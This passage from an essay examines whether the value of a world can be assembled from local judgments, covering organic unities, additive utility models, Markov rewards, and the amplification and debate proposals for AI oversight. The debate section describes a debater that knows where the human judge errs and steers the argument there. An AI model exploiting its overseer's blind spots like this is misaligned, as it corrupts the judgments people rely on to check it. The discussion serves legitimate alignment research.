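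A judge also cannot see authenticity in the present state of a thing. Two villages could be identical today even though families built one over six hundred years and a company finished the other last spring. If the old village is more valuable, a judge who visits both today will miss the difference. Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, which are the same in both villages, so he would have had to attribute the extra value to a larger whole made up of the old village and its past. Someone who values only experiences will deny that there is any extra value, provided visitors never find out that the other village is new.

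### Products instead of sums

Even if the parts of a world interact, a simple rule might still combine them. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that the value of a future may be closer to a product of factors than to a sum. A future could then go well in most respects and still lose most of its potential value through one flaw. For example, suppose people score three futures from 0 to 1 on five factors, such as freedom and the treatment of animals:

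| Scores on five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Adding the scores gives these futures the same total. Multiplying the scores ranks the evenly good future first and gives the one with four perfect scores a value of zero.

In many ordinary goods, one bad part can ruin the whole. The wrong shoes can ruin an outfit, and one guest who won't leave people alone can ruin a party. Yet theories of value tend to add up value across people, the moments of a life, the possible outcomes of a gamble, and separate values such as pleasure and knowledge. Some critics suspect that this adding causes many of the field's paradoxes. Their suspicion is more plausible for moments and separate values than for people and outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding across people, and the theory of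 rational choice supports adding across outcomes, but neither gives any reason to add across moments or separate values.

If the value of a whole is the product of its parts' scores, the parts can still be judged separately as long as every score is above zero. Logarithms then turn the product into a sum, as they did with Bergstrom's formula, so a higher score on any part is an improvement whatever the other scores are. The judges can report their scores, and a clerk can multiply them.

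Errors do more damage in a product, however. If all five judges overestimate their factor by 10%, a sum comes out 10% too high and a product 61% too high. Uncertainty is also harder to handle, because an expected product depends on the correlation between its factors, unlike the expected total of the blighted valleys. If two factors each have an even chance of being 1 or 0, their expected product is a quarter when they are independent and a half when they are always equal. The parts are also now aspects of the whole world instead of places in it, so a judge responsible for the treatment of animals can ignore freedom but has to find out about animals everywhere.

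### Putting the context into the part

Defenders of the sum can reply that many of these examples divide the whole into the wrong parts. Philosophers have developed this reply most fully for malicious pleasure. Suppose one person suffers, which is worth −10, and another enjoys watching, which is worth 3. The sum is −7, so the enjoyment seems to improve matters. But Moore and the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano thought that the combination is bad, and according to Heathwood it seems at least as bad as the suffering alone. Say it is worth −12.

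Thomas Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998) distinguishes two ways to account for the difference. On a holistic reading, the pleasure is still worth 3, and the combination of pleasure and suffering adds −5. On a conditional reading, pleasure taken in suffering is itself bad, worth −2. Kant's view of happiness was conditional in this way. Moore had to accept the holistic reading, because a cruel pleasure and a kind one might be the same in themselves and differ only in their objects.

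Both readings give the same total, but local judging fails for a different reason on each. A judge who sees only a smiling face reports 3. On the holistic reading, 3 is correct, but the clerk must add a term for the combination. On the conditional reading, 3 is a mistake that more context would have prevented.

The conditional reading suggests an additive reply, which is to include the context in the description of the part. According to Heathwood, Michael Zimmerman argues that the bare state of being pleased isn't specific enough to have a value, but a state like being pleased *by this person's suffering* is. The parts are then the suffering, at −10, and the pleasure in it, at −2, and they add up correctly. Feldman developed a general version of this reply, using what he called basic intrinsic value. A theorist first identifies the basic states, whose value doesn't derive from the value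 of anything smaller, and then adds up only these. If it matters that people get what they deserve, the basic state is a person's receiving a certain amount of happiness while deserving a certain amount.

A similar move is available when the parts are aspects of a life. Ruth Chang has argued that extra pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it, even if nothing else changes. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, reply that balance should count as a dimension of its own. They imagine one life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another that scores 100 and 50. If balance is worth minus twice the gap between the two scores, the first life gets 0 for balance and the second gets −100. The totals are then 100 and 50, so the balanced life ranks higher.

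Hedden and Muñoz aim to save a principle weaker than addition, which holds that something better in one respect and at least as good in every other is better overall. They also propose, as a working hypothesis, that overall value depends only on the dimensions. They mention that adding the square roots of the scores would let balance matter without making it a dimension. A life at 49 and 49 then beats one at 100 and 0, by 14 to 10, though its raw total is smaller. But on that view extra pleasure always improves a life, so someone who shares Chang's intuition still needs the third dimension.

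They apply the same treatment to cases of too much of a good thing. If courage means willingness to take risks, more of it is an improvement only up to a point, and the true dimension is how close a person comes to the right amount. Likewise, the relevant dimension for a latte is how close its ratio of milk to coffee is to the ideal. This is sensible, but someone who measures only the milk can't say how good the latte is. In the same way, a judge who sees only a life's pleasure, or only its meaning, can't assess the balance between them, so a third judge has to see both scores.

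### How large the parts become

The additive reply would be less interesting if it could rescue any valuation whatever, and Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that in one sense it can. He uses the philosopher Graham Oddie's version of Kant's case about happiness and virtue. The second column below has Brown's illustrative values, and the other columns follow from them:

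| The person is | Value | Virtue + desert | Value of the fact that the person is *not* like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 + 2 | −2 |
| virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 + 0 | 0 |
| vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| vicious and happy | 0 | 0 + 0 | 4 |

Happiness raises the total value by 2 in a virtuous person and lowers it by 2 in a vicious one, so the total can't be the sum of a score for virtue and a score for happiness. Like Schwarz, Oddie appeals to desert. If the parts are instead virtue, worth 4, and getting what one deserves, worth 2, the total is the sum of their values.

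Oddie's method has limits. Suppose a person's life has value only if the person is both virtuous and happy, so that the four combinations of virtue and happiness, each present or absent, have values of 6, 0, 0 and 0. No pair of independent features has values that add up to these numbers. (A product of two factors that can each be 1 or 0 has the same pattern.) Brown also notes that the method can't be applied to exactly five possibilities, because the number of combinations of independent features is never prime.

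Brown's own construction works for every finite set of possibilities. Its parts are negative facts, such as the fact that the person isn't both vicious and happy. Someone who is virtuous and happy fits none of the other three descriptions, so three of these facts hold, worth 0, 2 and 4. They add up to 6, as they should. The other rows work in the same way. In general, if there are n possibilities and their values total S, the fact that possibility i does not obtain is worth

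S / (n − 1) − (the value of possibility i).

The formula expresses even the value of the four valleys as a sum. The sixteen possible worlds have a total value of 752, so the fact that the world is not AAAA is worth about 10.1, and the fact that it is not AABB is worth about 2.1. Fifteen such facts hold in each world, and their values add up to that world's value, either 40 or 48. But calculating these numbers requires already knowing what all sixteen worlds are worth, which is the information local judgments were supposed to supply.

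Brown considers the objection that this is not a real sum, because the parts of a real sum should explain the value of the whole. He replies that he is discussing only whether the numbers add up. He also finds the explanatory view very implausible, since his smallest parts contain the least information and people should evaluate things with more information, not less. His example is the fact that someone either wins the lottery or gets killed. Whether they would want this to be true depends on which of the two happens, so a judge could not sensibly score the fact by itself.

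A holist can accept this and evaluate whole worlds first. *Is Evaluation Holistic?* (2008), a blog post, describes an approach that assigns values to complete worlds and derives attitudes to particular facts from those values. On one such analysis, a person wants something to be true if they prefer the nearest world where it is true to the nearest world where it isn't. The approach fits well with decision theory, which needs only the values of whole outcomes and their probabilities, but it doesn't help someone who can't already evaluate whole outcomes.

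Brown argues that additivity is a substantial claim only when the parts could exist on their own. Half a painting, for example, can hang on a wall by itself, and a painting may be good because its halves contrast, although neither half contains any contrast. He thinks that in such cases additivity is implausible and organic unities may be common. Regions and people are much more like halves of a painting than like negative facts, and they are what a local judge would normally see.

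Hedden and Muñoz rule out some artificial parts by requiring a dimension to be a genuine and distinct way of being good or bad. Balance is a plausible candidate for one, and so is getting what one deserves. The fact that the world isn't AABB is not. But this requirement restricts only what can count as a dimension, and it allows a dimension to depend on things that are far apart. How much a judge has to see varies from value to value:

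| What matters | What a judge has to see |
|---|---|
| Getting what one deserves | One person's character and fortunes |
| A friendship that both people feel | Both friends |
| A village's age | The village and its past |
| Bad years that lead to good ones | Most of a life |
| Equality | Every pair of people, or everyone at once |
| Variety across the valleys | All four valleys |

In the first few rows, the additive reply gives a local judge little extra work. An interviewer who meets Ann can also meet Bob, and a file on a person's happiness can include what the person deserves. Equality and variety take more work. The judge can still visit all four valleys, but with a billion people, nobody can compare everyone with everyone else.

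The parts that have value can be as large as the whole world. Brown considers Zimmerman's stricter standard, by which a fact has a value only if every way for it to be true is equally good. On that standard, only descriptions complete enough to settle everything that matters have values. Each possible world then has only one part that counts, the whole world, so its value is trivially the sum of the values of its parts, but the judge has to evaluate the entire world at once.

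## The view that parts interact, but only a few at a time

Dividing a world into parts doesn't help a judge who has to see the whole world before valuing any part, but it helps a lot if the judge only has to consider four or five things together. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with many features, have developed methods for interactions of about that size. They treat the value of an outcome as a sum in which each term can cover several interacting features, called *attributes*, and the same attribute can appear in more than one term. For a world, the attributes could be regions, or aspects of the whole such as health.

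### Kinds of independence

Decision analysts distinguish several ways attributes can fail to interact. The standard textbook is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). A set of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the rest if people rank its levels in the same order whatever the other attributes are. This is the same condition as separability. The set is *utility independent* if people also rank gambles over those levels in the same order. Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) introduced this stronger condition and showed that the additive formula is a special case of the formulas it allows.

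The difference matters when the future is uncertain. Suppose a village can have a poor, fair or good harvest. If its neighbour has no grain to spare, these are worth 0, 6 and 8. If the neighbour has plenty, they are worth 8, 9 and 12. The harvests rank the same way in both cases, so preferential independence holds. Now the village must choose between a safe seed that always gives a fair harvest and a risky one that gives a poor or a good harvest with equal probability. If the neighbour has no grain to spare, the safe seed is better, with a value of 6 against an average of 4. If the neighbour has plenty, the risky seed is better, with an average of 10 against 9. So someone who knows only about this village can rank its harvests, but must also know how much grain the neighbour has to choose the better seed.

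Even utility independence doesn't guarantee that utility is a sum. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove 2013, first presented in 1995) gives the example of someone for whom being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. This person prefers health to sickness whether or not they are wealthy, and wealth to poverty whether or not they are healthy. In one lottery, all four conditions are equally likely. In another, the person gets both goods or neither, with even odds. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but the first is worth 2 on average and the second 2.5, so this person cares whether the goods come together. *Additive independence* requires that people never care about this, and it holds exactly when utility is a sum of separate scores for the attributes.

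The example also shows a limit of the change of scale that worked on Bergstrom's formula. Adding 1 to the four utilities gives 6, 3, 2 and 1, which are the products of a health factor (3 or 1) and a wealth factor (2 or 1). Taking logarithms turns these products into sums and keeps the four conditions in the same order, but it also gives the two lotteries equal value, although the person prefers the second. A change of scale can therefore remove an interaction from a ranking of outcomes that are certain and still rank gambles incorrectly.

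In Keeney and Raiffa's theory, if every set of attributes is utility independent of the rest, utility must be either a sum or a product of single-attribute scores, up to a constant. If only the individual attributes are utility independent, the formula may also need a separate constant for every combination of attributes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

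### Sums over overlapping groups

In 1967, Peter Fishburn described a weaker condition, which Bacchus and Grove later called *generalized additive independence*. It allows attributes to interact within groups, and the groups can overlap. If there are m groups, the utility of an outcome x is

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ),

where x₁ is the part of the outcome that falls in the first group, and u₁ is a score that depends on nothing else.

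For example, suppose a town can have a clinic, a road and a market, with these values:

| The town has | No road | Road |
|---|---|---|
| neither clinic nor market | 0 | 0 |
| clinic only | 4 | 10 |
| market only | 1 | 8 |
| clinic and market | 5 | 18 |

The road makes both the clinic and the market more useful, so neither can have a fixed score. But the clinic adds the same amount with or without the market: 4 if there is no road and 10 if there is one. The value of the town is therefore a score for the clinic and road together, plus a score for the road and market together:

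u(clinic, road, market) = u₁(clinic, road) + u₂(road, market).

Fishburn's theorem gives the exact condition for such a formula. People must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every arrangement of each group. In the town, people may care whether the clinic and the road come together. But they must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to each combination of clinic and road and to each combination of road and market.

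We can't reliably value a town by asking one judge how good the clinic and road are, asking another about the road and market, and adding the answers. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) explain why in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, a paper first presented in 2005. Both groups include the road, so points can be moved from one group's score to the other's without changing any town's total. Suppose we take 10 points from the first score whenever there is a road, and add 10 to the second. The first score for a clinic with a road drops from 10 to 0, while a clinic without a road still scores 4, as if roads were bad for clinics. Infinitely many sets of scores can therefore produce the same total values, so a group's score has no meaning by itself.

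### Asking about a few attributes at a time

Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by asking questions whose answers don't depend on how the credit is divided. An analyst first chooses a default level for every attribute. In the town, the default can be that nothing exists. The analyst then lists each group's *neighbours*, which are the attributes outside the group that appear in another group with one of its members. The market is a neighbour of the clinic and road group because it shares a group with the road. A theatre whose value depended only on whether there was a market would not be a neighbour of that group.

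Next, the judge evaluates the arrangements of one group while its neighbours stay at their defaults. Without a market, having both the clinic and the road is best, and having neither is worst. The analyst asks, "At what probability of getting both, rather than neither, would you be indifferent between that gamble and a clinic with no road?" The answer is 0.4, because a clinic with no road is worth 4 on a scale from 0 for neither to 10 for both. A road with no clinic scores 0. The judge doesn't need to know about the theatre, because it would add the same amount to every option.

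The judge does have to know whether the town has a market. If it does, a clinic without a road is worth 5 in total and a road without a clinic is worth 8, on a range that now runs from 1 to 18. Their local scores become about 0.24 and 0.41. So a judge who prefers the clinic when there is no market prefers the road when there is one, and a question that didn't mention the market would have no fixed answer.

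The same procedure gives a market without a road a local score of 0.125, since it is worth 1 and a market with a road is worth 8. There are now two scales from 0 to 1, but we can't tell from the judge's answers how large one is compared with the other. If everything to do with the market were worth ten times as much, the judge would give the same answers, but a town with only a market would be worth 10 instead of 1, and so more than a town with only a clinic. Graders who score an AI's output against a list of criteria need weights for the same reason.

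Some questions therefore have to be about whole outcomes. For each group, the judge places two complete towns on a common scale, one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, with everything else at its default. If the default is also the worst possible outcome, as it is here, one question per group is enough. On a scale from the empty town to the full one, a town with only a clinic and road scores 10/18, or about 0.56, and a town with only a road and market scores about 0.44. A clinic alone is then worth 0.4 × 0.56, or about 0.22 of the full town, which matches the 4 out of 18 in the table. To value a full outcome, the analyst adds up the values of the groups and subtracts any value counted in two of them. If the road had value of its own, for instance, both groups would include it, and the analyst would subtract it once.

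Braziunas and Boutilier tried the method on a model of car rental with 26 attributes, which allow 61,917,364,224 different cars. Somebody who valued one car per second would need almost two thousand years to value them all. The model has 13 groups of at most five attributes and only 378 parameters, so at the same speed that person could finish in under seven minutes, including at most 26 questions about whole cars. The computer doesn't need every answer to recommend a car. Choosing the questions most likely to improve its recommendation cut the loss from choosing a worse car by at least half within 50 questions, while random questions cut it by at most 20% after 100.

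No people took part in that experiment. The computer generated preferences at random, answered its own questions without errors, and already had the whole-car values. The result shows how much can follow from correct answers, but not whether people would give them. For judging worlds, the whole-outcome questions are also the hardest part. Braziunas and Boutilier wanted few of them because people struggle to compare complete outcomes with more than a handful of attributes. Some would still remain, each about an entire world with one group of attributes at its best or worst. A mistake in one of those answers would inflate or shrink the value of everything in its group.

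The analyst also has to know the groups before asking any questions. Braziunas and Boutilier left finding them to later work, and so did *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), a follow-up that combines local and whole-outcome questions to limit the worst possible mistake. Bacchus and Grove think that people are fairly good at judging which attributes are relevant to which, but that discovering the groups directly is probably unreasonable. They suggest relying on simpler tests of independence, although these can miss existing structure.

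### A slip of paper for the valleys

Tests for independence can miss this structure, as the valleys from the first example show. Suppose there were only three valleys, with the same 8 points for variety. The bonus is then a sum over pairs, worth 4 for each pair of valleys with different ways of life. No pair differs in AAA, and two pairs differ in AAB. But all three pairs interact, so an analyst who tested the valleys for independence would find none. Bacchus and Grove make the same point with a similar formula, in which value is a sum over pairs but every attribute interacts with every other.

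With four valleys, scoring pairs no longer captures the variety bonus, since AAAB has three differing pairs and AABB has four, although both worlds get the same bonus. Scoring groups of three doesn't work either. Of the sixteen worlds, half have an even number of B valleys and half have an odd number. Any score that ignores at least one valley has the same total over both halves, because switching the ignored valley matches each even world with an odd world that gets the same score. If value were a sum of such scores, the two halves would have equal totals. But the even worlds total 368 and the odd ones total 384, so the variety bonus requires a score that depends on all four valleys.

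Adding a variable makes the interaction small again. Let S record which ways of life survive: only A, only B, or both. The clerk's rule from the first example, 10 for each valley plus 8 if S is "both", is then a sum in which each term depends on a single variable. S still depends on every valley, but the clerk can work it out by walking from one valley to the next and writing each new way of life on a slip of paper. Each step requires only the slip and the current valley, and the slip never needs more than two entries, however many valleys there are. The sum can include S because, as Bacchus and Grove explain, Fishburn's theorem still holds when fixed rules tie some variables to others.

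For other values, the clerk has to write more on the slip. If inequality is the gap between the richest person and the poorest, the clerk needs only the highest and lowest incomes so far. If it depends on the gap between every pair of people, the clerk needs the number of people at each income level, which is much more to record but still far less than a description of everybody. Friendship is harder, because the clerk may have to keep a note of who cares about whom until reaching the other person.

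As before, only somebody who has considered whole worlds can tell the clerk what to record. A visitor to one valley has no reason to report its way of life rather than the colour of its roofs, and no number of such visitors will notice that the last B valley has gone. The designer of the slip chooses what to record only once, so the task is much easier than valuing every possible world, but an error in the slip affects every world in the same way. If future people develop a third way of life that the designer never imagined, a clerk with boxes for A and B may record nothing.

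### When any combination can matter

If any combination of parts may have special value, no choice of questions can keep the work small. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved this for auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods, in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. They showed that any method that always finds the most valuable way to divide L items between two bidders must communicate at least 2^L − 1 numbers, even if both bidders are honest. That is as many numbers as one bidder would need to report the value of every possible bundle, which for 30 items is 1,073,741,823.

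Suppose Ann values an orchard at 3, a well at 4 and the pair at 10, and Bob values them at 6, 7 and 10. Every division is worth 10 in total, whether Ann gets both, Bob gets both, Ann gets the orchard and Bob the well (3 + 7), or Ann gets the well and Bob the orchard (4 + 6). If Ann valued any one of her bundles slightly more, giving her that bundle would become the only best choice. So nobody can confirm that a division is best without determining her exact value for every bundle. For any values Ann might have, Nisan and Segal construct values for Bob that make all divisions equally good, so the same reasoning applies to any number of items.

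Accepting an imperfect answer doesn't help much. Two bidders can always secure at least half of the possible value by giving everything to whoever values the whole collection more, but guaranteeing any more than half with 30 items takes at least 155 million bits. Even without complementary goods, when each extra item adds less the more a bidder already has, finding the exact best division still takes exponentially many numbers, though a simple procedure secures half of the value with one number per bidder per item. If values are additive, or satisfy a strict condition under which goods act only as substitutes, a single price for each item is enough to confirm the best division.

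Judging a world differs from dividing goods between two people. To decide which of two given worlds is better, a judge has to evaluate only those two, however many others are possible. The theorem applies more closely to an AI that searches a huge number of futures for the best one when knowledge of what makes them good is spread over many people. Nisan and Segal conclude that enormous communication can be avoided only if the values are known beforehand to belong to some restricted class.

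A limit on the size of interactions defines such a class. Suppose a world has 30 features that are each present or absent, and no interaction involves more than three. One number for each feature, pair and triple then fixes the value of every possible world. That takes 4,525 numbers instead of more than a billion, even if nobody knows which triples matter. But the four valleys already exceed a limit of three unless somebody thinks of the slip.

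### Adding up a history step by step

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, divides value over time. The system receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to maximise the expected total. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that maximising such a total is enough to express everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

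The value of a history can always be split into rewards for single steps if each reward can depend on everything that happened before it. Let u(h) be the value of the history so far, and let the reward for a new event be the change it makes, u(history with the event) − u(history without it). These changes add up to the value of the full history. Suppose that people settle three valleys and choose first A, then A, then B. If the value goes from 0 to 10 to 20 to 38, the rewards are 10, 10 and 18. A judge has to know that the first two valleys chose A to see that 18 is the correct reward for the third. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same construction to text, where the reward for each step may depend on all the text up to that point. Like Brown's sums over negative facts, the construction works for any values, because it starts from values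 already assigned to the wholes.

Practical systems usually need a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest event. For that, Bowling and colleagues require the usual axioms for rational choice between gambles, plus one more. Putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but it must not create a difference or reverse one. In symbols, the value of an event t followed by a future h must be

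u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount on what follows. If γ could also be larger than 1, the new axiom would amount to separability between past and future: what has already happened never changes which future is better.

Variety breaks this rule in two steps. Settling one valley is worth 10 whether it chooses A or B. If the first valley chose A, a second that chooses A brings the total to 20, and one that chooses B brings it to 28. No discount can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 8. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one of its examples, which has the same form, an agent must act differently in two situations. Reviewing this work in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) add that the result of Bowling and colleagues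 also depends on how they define a preference between two ways of acting. One way counts as better if its outcomes are eventually always better, however long the comparison goes back and forth first. Abel and Ho consider this definition natural but not the only option.

Adding a record of the past to the description of an agent's situation often solves the problem here too. For example, suppose an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. It can't follow that rule using only the latest event, but it can if the description includes the running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies this kind of running total, and Abel and Ho mention that a running total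 allows goals such as keeping a quantity within a range. *RLAF* (2025) uses a small automaton to track which subtasks an agent has finished when their order matters.

For interactions over time, Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a general account of what belongs on the slip. He treats two histories as the same if they leave the world in the same physical state, the person finds them equally good under every plan for what comes next, and they remain equivalent after any further step. Under his assumptions, grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory that allows step-by-step evaluation. When people settle the valleys in turn, AB and BA can share an entry, while AA and BB each need their own, as on the clerk's slip. The right summary can therefore be derived from a person's values rather than guessed. But Haskell starts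 from preferences over complete histories, and a person who could state all of those could judge without the summary.

Some values don't fit a single total even with more memory. A person might refuse any loss of safety, however small, for any gain in comfort. This breaks the continuity axiom, under which a small enough chance of something worse can always be balanced against something better. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that such preferences need a ranked list of rewards, with the second mattering only when the first is tied.

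How much weight to give different times is also a moral choice. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that no standard way of combining rewards over time is neutral, because each reduces the influence of some consequences. A fixed cutoff excludes everything after it. If future value shrinks by 1% a year, a good life 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of one today. Averaging over an endless future treats all times equally, but a catastrophe that eventually ends has no effect on the average.

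Developers often learn rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories, such as short clips of a system's behaviour. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the standard method assumes that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. But as *SP3O* (2026) points out, someone may prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen after it ends. If so, the method will credit the steps in the clip with value that comes from later steps. One way to avoid this is to compare complete trajectories, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does. The total then includes everything the person could be judging, but it is harder to tell which steps made the trajectory good.

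## Dividing the judging when the value does not divide

Overlapping groups and step-by-step rewards are both ways to write the value of a world as a sum of manageable terms. People can also keep the value whole and divide only the work of finding it. For example, a computer can find the highest number in a long list by comparing two numbers at a time, without writing that number as a sum.

Four people can each visit one valley and write down its score and its way of life. For AABB, their notes are "10, A", "10, A", "10, B" and "10, B". Two more people each combine a pair of notes by adding the scores and listing every way of life, which gives "20, A" and "20, B". A judge at the top combines these into "40, A and B" and adds 8 because both ways of life survive. The total is 48, which is correct, and nobody has read more than two short notes. The clerk with the slip of paper did the same job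 one valley at a time. Combining notes in a tree lets people work in parallel, and twenty levels of pairs are enough for a million valleys.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, calls this kind of judging factored evaluation. He wants a way to get good answers from experts who know far more than the person asking and who care only about their score. That person can't grade answers to "Should I get laser eye surgery?", because opposite answers can look equally good. But almost anyone can grade a summary of the factors a clinical trial mentions, and he aims to work up from easy tasks like this to the hard question. In his main example, two experts disagree about whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice, could have worked. A judge who has read nothing about it asks for the best argument on one side and learns that a television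 programme built a small boat from the material. The judge then asks whether the programme's makers expected it to work at full scale, and only has to choose between two quotations, one of which shows that they doubted it.

### A person who consults copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, which uses such a tree to train an AI. A person splits a hard question into several easier ones, copies of the AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to predict the combined result directly.

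At first the AI answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions they can work out alone. The AI learns to copy these simple answers. With the AI's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the AI learns those answers too. In the valleys example, it would learn to report on one valley, then on a pair, then on all four. Nobody has to run the whole tree, because at each level a trained copy of the AI replaces everything below. If all goes well, the final AI approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. It doesn't have to divide the problem as the tree does, and may learn to consider it as a whole.

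The 8 points for variety are counted when somebody combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the AI could estimate costs, compare waiting times and identify groups of passengers that a design would serve badly. A person then has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth and which risks are acceptable. These are value judgments, and the hope is that the AI will learn them from how the person makes them, without a formula specified in advance.

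The top judge can also ask questions one after another, which helps keep the answers short. Suppose the judge cares about the median income in a world of two districts, each with three households, and the district medians are 5 and 7. The overall median is 6 if the incomes are 5, 5, 5 and 7, 7, 7, but 5.5 if they are 1, 5, 6 and 2, 7, 7. So the district medians aren't enough to determine the overall median, and in a large world, reporting every income would defeat the purpose of dividing the judging. But the judge can ask each district how many of its households earn less than some figure, add the answers, and adjust the figure until it closes in on the median.

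### Two debaters and one valley

Debate reduces the human work further, because the judge follows only one path through the tree. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe two AI systems that propose answers and take turns making short statements to win over a human judge. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches or anything else that might matter. If both are strong debaters, each would have chosen a better line of argument if one existed, so the line they did choose is evidence about all the others.

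A debate can also check a total without a full recount. Irving and colleagues show this for the number of primes below a very large number, and the same procedure works for a world of 1,024 valleys. Alice claims that the note for the whole world is "10,240, A and B", which makes the world worth 10,248 with the bonus. She also gives a note for each half, and the judge checks that the two combine into the note for the whole. If the note for the whole is false, the note for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. After ten halvings they are arguing about a single valley, and the judge visits it. The variety bonus belongs to no single valley, but this causes no difficulty because the judge can calculate it from the note for the whole world.

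Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. The class includes many rules for valuing a world that aren't sums, such as bonuses for variety and measures of inequality. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, since real debaters have limited computing power. Whether debate works with people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiments.

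The judge also needs some facts that the debaters can't fake. Debaters can reveal a small region of a huge image and argue about that, but a debate about a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin. This requirement seriously restricts debates about a future world, because nobody can visit a valley that doesn't exist yet. The judge would have to rely on predictions, as the SmartVault's owner relies on a predicted video.

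### How errors accumulate

If 1,000 people each make one judgment, and each judgment has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. So at least one is wrong about 63% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would require each person to be wrong only about once in 100,000 judgments.

How much damage one error does depends on how the answers combine:

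| Question about 1,000 valleys | Effect of one wrong answer |
|---|---|
| What are they worth in total, at 10 each? | The total is off by at most 0.1% if the wrong score lies between 0 and 20 |
| Are most of them happy, when 700 are? | None |
| Are all of them free of slavery, when they are? | The verdict is wrong |

Asking three people each question and following the majority would cut the chance of a wrong answer from one in a thousand to about three in a million. The chance of any error among the 1,000 answers would then be about 0.3%. But this works only if their mistakes are independent. If all three visit a quiet village and miss that its people are afraid to speak, a hundred more visitors may miss it too.

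In amplification, errors also pass up the tree. Christiano and colleagues note that answers become slightly less accurate with each level, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below. Debate needs fewer judgments, but the debaters choose where the judge looks. In the world of 1,024 valleys, the judge combines ten pairs of notes and visits one valley, and the chance of an error in these eleven judgments is only about 1% if neither debater exploits the judge's mistakes. But if the judge would misjudge just one valley and Bob knows which, he can dispute Alice's true claims until the debate reaches that valley. The 63% figure is therefore more realistic against a debater who understands the judge's weaknesses.

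Some uses tolerate errors better than others. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company. The argument for its safety rests on four claims: that it has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its setting tolerates some errors. The last claim is plausible for research that others can repeat, but much less so for an irreversible choice between futures.

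### Finding the right questions

Critics of this approach, also called problem factorization, think that most of the work of solving a problem is finding a good way to split it. Ten engineers can design a better device than one, but they often do it by constantly explaining things to each other. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a change to the software, and nobody will notice this if one person sees only the laser and another only the software. Assembly lines and competitive markets show that some problems split well. But a method that keeps splitting problems until every piece is manageable will fail if one essential piece is still unmanageable and nobody can split it.

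The danger in dividing a world among several judges is that they miss a pattern because each sees only part of it. Suppose one visitor notices that many houses in a valley have blue doors and thinks nothing of it. A visitor to another valley learns that the police paint a door blue when they have taken somebody away. The second fact is alarming, so the visitor will probably report it to the top judge, who can then ask about the doors in every valley. If neither fact were alarming by itself, nobody would think to ask about the doors in other valleys.

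Christiano and colleagues reply that amplification needs only a small improvement. If ten copies of the AI working together do only 10% better than one, the AI can still learn from them. The copies can work in sequence when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no conflicting interests. Human organisations lack these advantages and still often outperform individuals. But the experiments by Christiano and colleagues used puzzles that a hand-written program split into pieces, so the results don't show whether people can split real problems.

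The critics doubt that conflicting interests are the main difficulty, since coordination is hard in large organisations even though most people in them are trying to help. They also think a large tree is dangerous, because if each person passes on whatever seems most important, a false but gripping message can reach the top. A rule that every note must consist of a number and a letter would stop such messages, but it would also stop a true report about the blue doors.

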